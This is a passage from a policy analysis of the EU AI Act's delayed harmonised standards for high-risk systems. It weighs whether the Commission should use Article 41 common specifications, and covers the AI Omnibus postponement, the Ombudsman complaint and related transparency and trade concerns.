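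| Common specification | The Commission, after a vote by member states | Yes | It must justify a solution that is at least equivalent |
| Code of practice for general-purpose models | Independent experts draft it with input from industry and others, and the Commission assesses it | No | It must show another adequate way of complying |
| Guidelines | The Commission | No | It must show that it meets the Act |

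Article 41(3) gives common specifications the same presumption of conformity as harmonised standards. The Commission's FAQ describes this presumption as "unique to harmonised standards", which is correct in the context of the remark, a comparison with codes of practice.

In July 2026, Parliament and the Council removed the Commission's power to approve a code of practice by implementing act, partly because the codes have "limited legal effect". The Commission now publishes an assessment of whether a code is adequate. A provider of a general-purpose model can still rely on an adequate code to demonstrate compliance.

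Guidelines are the easiest for the Commission to issue because they require neither a failed standardisation request nor a vote by member states. The Act already requires the Commission to publish guidelines on applying the high-risk requirements, and CADE, citing documents seen by the news outlet Euractiv, reports that it planned further non-binding guidelines in case the standards were not ready. An authority would probably hesitate to penalise a provider for following the Commission's advice. But the provider would still have to prove that its system meets the Act, and a court could disagree with the Commission's interpretation. Guidelines also would not let the casino software company avoid a notified body, because Article 43 gives that option only to providers that have applied harmonised standards or common specifications.

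## The dispute over using Article 41 while AI standards are late

CEN and CENELEC have missed two deadlines for the AI Act standards. The Commission's 2023 request (M/593) gave them until April 2025, and its replacement (M/613) gave them until 31 August 2025. The second deadline was unrealistic from the start. Two months before the Commission set it, the two organisations had said publicly that the work would "extend into 2026", as Kroet reported in *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act*.

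Adam Leon Smith, who writes a newsletter on AI standards, partly attributes the delay to JTC 21's size and diversity, which slowed consensus. He also notes that the Commission asked for standards in areas with no existing state of the art. In February 2025, a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of technical detail, their scope and how they fitted together.

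CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes exceptional measures that the two organisations' technical boards agreed on in October 2025. A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts and send them to the working groups for final comments. After a positive public enquiry, the national bodies would skip the formal vote. JTC 21 would address the enquiry comments in the next version of the standard rather than the one about to be published.

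| Source of the date | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| M/593, May 2023 | April 2025 | Missed |
| M/613, June 2025 | 31 August 2025 | Missed |
| Acceleration measures, October 2025 | Last quarter of 2026 | One standard cited by late October 2026 |
| Later forecast reported by CADE | April 2027 for several standards | Open |

The only completed standard is EN 18286, which covers quality management. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026 and the Commission cited it on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. A week later, European Parliament Research listed all the other standards as still in development.

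### Whether the conditions are met

Two of the three conditions in Article 41 are fairly easy to apply. The Commission has requested standards for the high-risk requirements, and CEN and CENELEC have missed the deadline. The Commission has itself called the subject complex, and it would still have to explain why technical complexity does not excuse the delay.

The citation of EN 18286 probably does not prevent the Commission from using Article 41. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents the standard mainly as a way to comply with Article 17, which Article 41 does not cover. The standard also addresses risk management, human oversight, data quality and cybersecurity, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), but it does so as part of a company's management system.

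The remaining condition, that the Commission does not expect to cite a standard "within a reasonable period", is the hardest to meet. The Commission cited EN 18286 three months after its adoption. If CEN and CENELEC adopt another standard at the end of April 2027 and the Commission works at the same pace, it will cite that standard at the end of July, four months before the rules for Annex III systems start to apply. The Commission would struggle to argue that this is an unreasonably long wait.

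The answer could be different for a draft at an earlier stage. EN 18286 took almost a year from the start of its public enquiry to citation. A draft that entered its enquiry in early December 2026 and took equally long would reach the Official Journal around 19 November 2027, two weeks before the rules apply. Providers could not redesign a credit-scoring system in two weeks, so the Commission could reasonably conclude that the standard would come too late. The Commission would then have less than a year to write, consult on and adopt its own text, when JTC 21 had not finished one in three and a half years. The medical-device specifications all took more than three years from the adoption of their parent laws.

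A longer wait for the standards makes common specifications easier to justify but harder to finish in time.

The Commission could save time by taking over JTC 21's unfinished drafts, but it would probably need permission from CEN and CENELEC, whose standards it would be replacing, because experts assign them the exploitation rights in their contributions. The Commission could also begin technical work early. Article 41 requires it to notify the committee of member states before it prepares a draft implementing act, which seems to leave room for preliminary studies by the JRC.

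The postponement of the high-risk rules has made the third condition harder to meet. In autumn 2025, these rules were due to apply in August 2026, a few months before the new target for the standards, so the Commission could have argued that the standards would come too late. However, Article 41 did not apply until 2 August 2026, so providers would have had no time to prepare even if a specification had been ready. Under the new dates, the Commission has time to write specifications, but CEN and CENELEC also have time to finish the standards.

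### What the Commission did instead

The Commission gave its first, vague public hint of a fallback in April 2025, when its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said it might consider "temporary alternative solutions", as Kroet reported in *EU Commission ready to step in if AI standards delayed*. He described these as guidance for providers, which need not mean common specifications. Smith doubted that either the Commission or industry would accept such alternatives.

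By October the Commission had decided against common specifications for the time being. Its officials told EU lawmakers that they had neither the time nor the resources, according to *EU Commission not considering mandatory requirements despite AI standards delays* (Bertuzzi, 2025).

A month later the Commission proposed to postpone the high-risk rules. The law firm MoFo's briefing *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that the proposal deferred the obligations until standards, common specifications, guidelines or similar support became available. Once the Commission had confirmed this, the rules would have applied after six months for Annex III systems and after twelve months for AI in regulated products. Without that confirmation, they would have applied on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. A common specification could therefore have made the rules apply sooner, but so could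 guidelines, which are much easier to issue.

This would have left companies with an uncertain start date. A bank planning a new credit-scoring system might have had only six months' notice, and the Commission would have decided when those six months began. Parliament and the Council kept the two final dates but removed the trigger, so the rules start on those dates whether or not standards exist. The law firm Cooley reports that the AI Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline.

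In recital 40, the legislators attribute the postponement partly to the late arrival of "standards, common specifications, and alternative guidance". The European Commission had not planned any common specifications, but their inclusion suggests that the legislators regarded them as one of the tools companies should have had. They add that, for legal certainty and to avoid further delays, the Commission should have support measures in place "in due time". Guidance would satisfy this, so the recital does not oblige the Commission to use Article 41. But if the standards are delayed again, the Commission can no longer wait for the start date to move with them, because only a new law could change that date.

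The Commission gave its most detailed explanation in February 2026, in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. It wrote that it was not planning common specifications "at this stage" but could issue guidance to fill the gaps. It said it would reconsider if CEN and CENELEC delivered standards that failed its assessment. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have announced any move to use Article 41 since that reply.

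If the Commission waited for a finished standard to fail, it would know exactly what was wrong and might only have to replace the defective part. But if it rejected a standard as late as July 2027, it would have about four months to draft a replacement, consult the advisory forum and get it through a vote of member states.

Guidelines have been the main fallback. CADE reports that the Commission hoped they would reduce pressure for further postponements, after some governments had called for parts of the Act to be frozen until standards were available. But the Commission missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for guidelines on the high-risk rules and produced a draft only in May, according to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. By then, more than 110 European businesses had lobbied for a two-year pause, largely because they had neither standards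 nor guidance.

### Certainty for companies

The main commercial argument for common specifications is that companies would know how to comply. Even Kommerskollegium, which is otherwise wary of common specifications, accepts that the lack of standards burdens business.

Smith cites EU radio equipment law, where there were no harmonised standards for certain cybersecurity obligations until 2025. Without them, nearly all manufacturers had to plan on using a notified body instead of assessing their own products. Providers of face recognition systems will be in much the same position in December 2027 if they have neither standards nor common specifications.

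Regnier responded to worries about the delay by saying that the standards "are not mandatory" and that providers can develop high-risk systems without them. This is true, but he also said standards would make compliance much easier.

How much a common specification would help depends on the product. A company selling CV-sorting software can assess its own system with or without one. A specification with a badly chosen accuracy metric could even leave the company worse off, because it would have to justify using a different metric. A face recognition company has more to gain because it could avoid assessment by a notified body, but probably only with a complete set of specifications, which would take the longest to write.

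### Who decides about fundamental rights

Some choices in these standards are political as well as technical. For instance, a standard on bias may have to specify which groups a provider must compare and how large a difference in error rates is acceptable. Supporters of a stronger public role object to leaving such choices to private organisations.

Corporate Europe Observatory, a civil society organisation that monitors corporate lobbying, took this objection to the Ombudsman in July 2025. It described AI standard-setting as "heavily unbalanced and dominated by a few large companies". It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients, and open up the minutes and working documents of JTC 21. The complaint did not ask for common specifications, but it helps the case for them, because under Article 41 the Commission is responsible for the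 text and governments vote on it.

In its reply, the Commission cited a 2025 survey in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. It also argued that the work needs industry's technical knowledge and that companies are the main users of the standards.

The survey is weak evidence against the complaint because a headcount does not show who writes the text, and an "independent" expert could be a consultant to technology companies. The Commission also acknowledged that it has no official statistics on whom the experts represent.

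But common specifications might not give consumer groups and trade unions more influence. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller companies, leads the JTC 21 working group on risk and quality management. The European Trade Union Confederation leads a task group on inclusiveness, and the consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group. The EU helps fund such work, giving ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year across all areas of standardisation. Under Article 41, such organisations could advise the Commission but would have no guaranteed role in drafting the specifications.

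The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, decided the case on 25 November 2026. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration. She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and that the standards undergo "meaningful substantive review" before the Commission approves them. But she stressed the importance of transparency and suggested ways the Commission could encourage the standards bodies to be more open.

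The European Ombudsman's decision weakens the claim that common specifications are the only way to gain public control over the content. If the Commission's review is meaningful, it can refuse to cite a standard that protects people poorly. But refusing a standard does not produce a better one. Nor does the Ombudsman's finding of no maladministration mean that JTC 21 is balanced or that its drafts are good. In September 2025, she had asked the Commission whether it would replace deficient standards with common specifications, but she gave no view in her published findings on whether it should.

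Her point about transparency would also apply to the Commission if it used Article 41, because she was referring to all procedures for designing measures that play a key role in implementing EU law, with harmonised standards as an example. A common specification written by a few officials and unnamed consultants would be open to much the same complaint.

### Free access to the rules

Free access to common specifications has become less of an advantage since the *Public.Resource.Org* judgment. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission accepted that it must disclose standards that form part of EU law. A provider can therefore get a cited standard by requesting it, although downloading a regulation is simpler.

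The difference is larger while the text is still being written. CEN and CENELEC share their working documents only with participants, and the Commission argues that it must refuse requests for drafts and minutes to protect the two bodies' commercial interests. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, European Ombudsman Anjinho pointed out that the Court had not decided whether the public interest might require access to such documents. For common specifications, the Commission would hold the drafts itself and could not rely on the standards bodies' commercial interests in the same way. It also usually publishes draft implementing acts for public comment.

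### Whether the Commission could write them

The officials who spoke to lawmakers in October 2025 objected that they did not have enough people or time to write common specifications. This is easy to believe because the guidelines were late, even though guidelines need less technical detail than a specification.

However, the Commission told the Ombudsman that it has the expertise to assess the finished standards itself. It has seven officials registered as observers in JTC 21 and can call on the JRC. The two positions are compatible, because an official can see that a robustness test is too vague to reproduce without being able to design a better one. The legislators have since urged the Commission to give its AI Office enough permanent technical staff, but for enforcement rather than for writing specifications.

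Whether common specifications would help depends on why the standards are late. If JTC 21's experts know how to measure bias but cannot agree on which measure to require, the Commission can choose one and put it to a vote. But it cannot create a reliable method by adopting an implementing act if nobody has one. Smith's account suggests that both problems exist, so common specifications might work for some requirements and not for others. Logging is probably a better candidate than robustness, because listing the events to record requires less new science.

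### Consensus and pressure on the standards bodies

The Commission continued to support JTC 21 partly because of the consensus among industry and societal groups. Kommerskollegium worries that common specifications would lack this consensus. It matters because companies are more likely to use a method their own engineers have tested and accepted.

The acceleration measures have weakened this argument. According to CMS's *Speed vs Safety* (2025), several members of the committee warned that a smaller drafting group and fewer steps could undermine consensus. The fast-tracked drafts cover trustworthiness, datasets and bias, which are among the subjects where broad agreement matters most. CEN and CENELEC reply that the working groups still see each draft and that the public enquiry remains open to everyone. The process still allows more participation than Article 41 guarantees, but by a smaller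 margin than before.

Another possible reason to prepare common specifications is to make the standards bodies work faster. They have an interest in keeping the work, and a credible competitor might help them settle their disagreements. The events of October 2025 offer little support for this. CEN and CENELEC adopted measures to speed up their work at a meeting on 14 to 16 October, and Bertuzzi's report that the Commission was not considering common specifications appeared on the 15th. The approaching deadline and the Commission's complaints seem to have been enough to make them act, but not to get the standards finished on time. More pressure might also lead to more of the kind of shortcuts that committee members criticised.

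### International standards and duplicated work

Kommerskollegium is also concerned about trade. World Trade Organization rules require governments to base technical regulations on international standards where relevant. If the Commission wrote its own methods, a company selling the same system in Europe and Japan might have to test it twice.

For AI, however, European specifications are likely to diverge somewhat from international standards whoever writes them. CEN and CENELEC wrote EN 18286 because ISO/IEC 42001 did not fit the Act. Common specifications would add to this divergence only where the two bodies' joint committee, JTC 21, would have stayed closer to international practice.

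Writing a common specification could also waste effort. The Commission might spend a year on one for data quality and have to repeal it a few months later, when a harmonised standard replaces it. Providers would then have to check their tests against the new standard.

Providers may have to adapt twice even if the Commission never uses Article 41. JTC 21 plans to start revising the fast-tracked standards as soon as they are published, and the law firm CMS has told its clients to expect late changes. A provider that adopts the first version in 2027 could face a second one soon afterwards.
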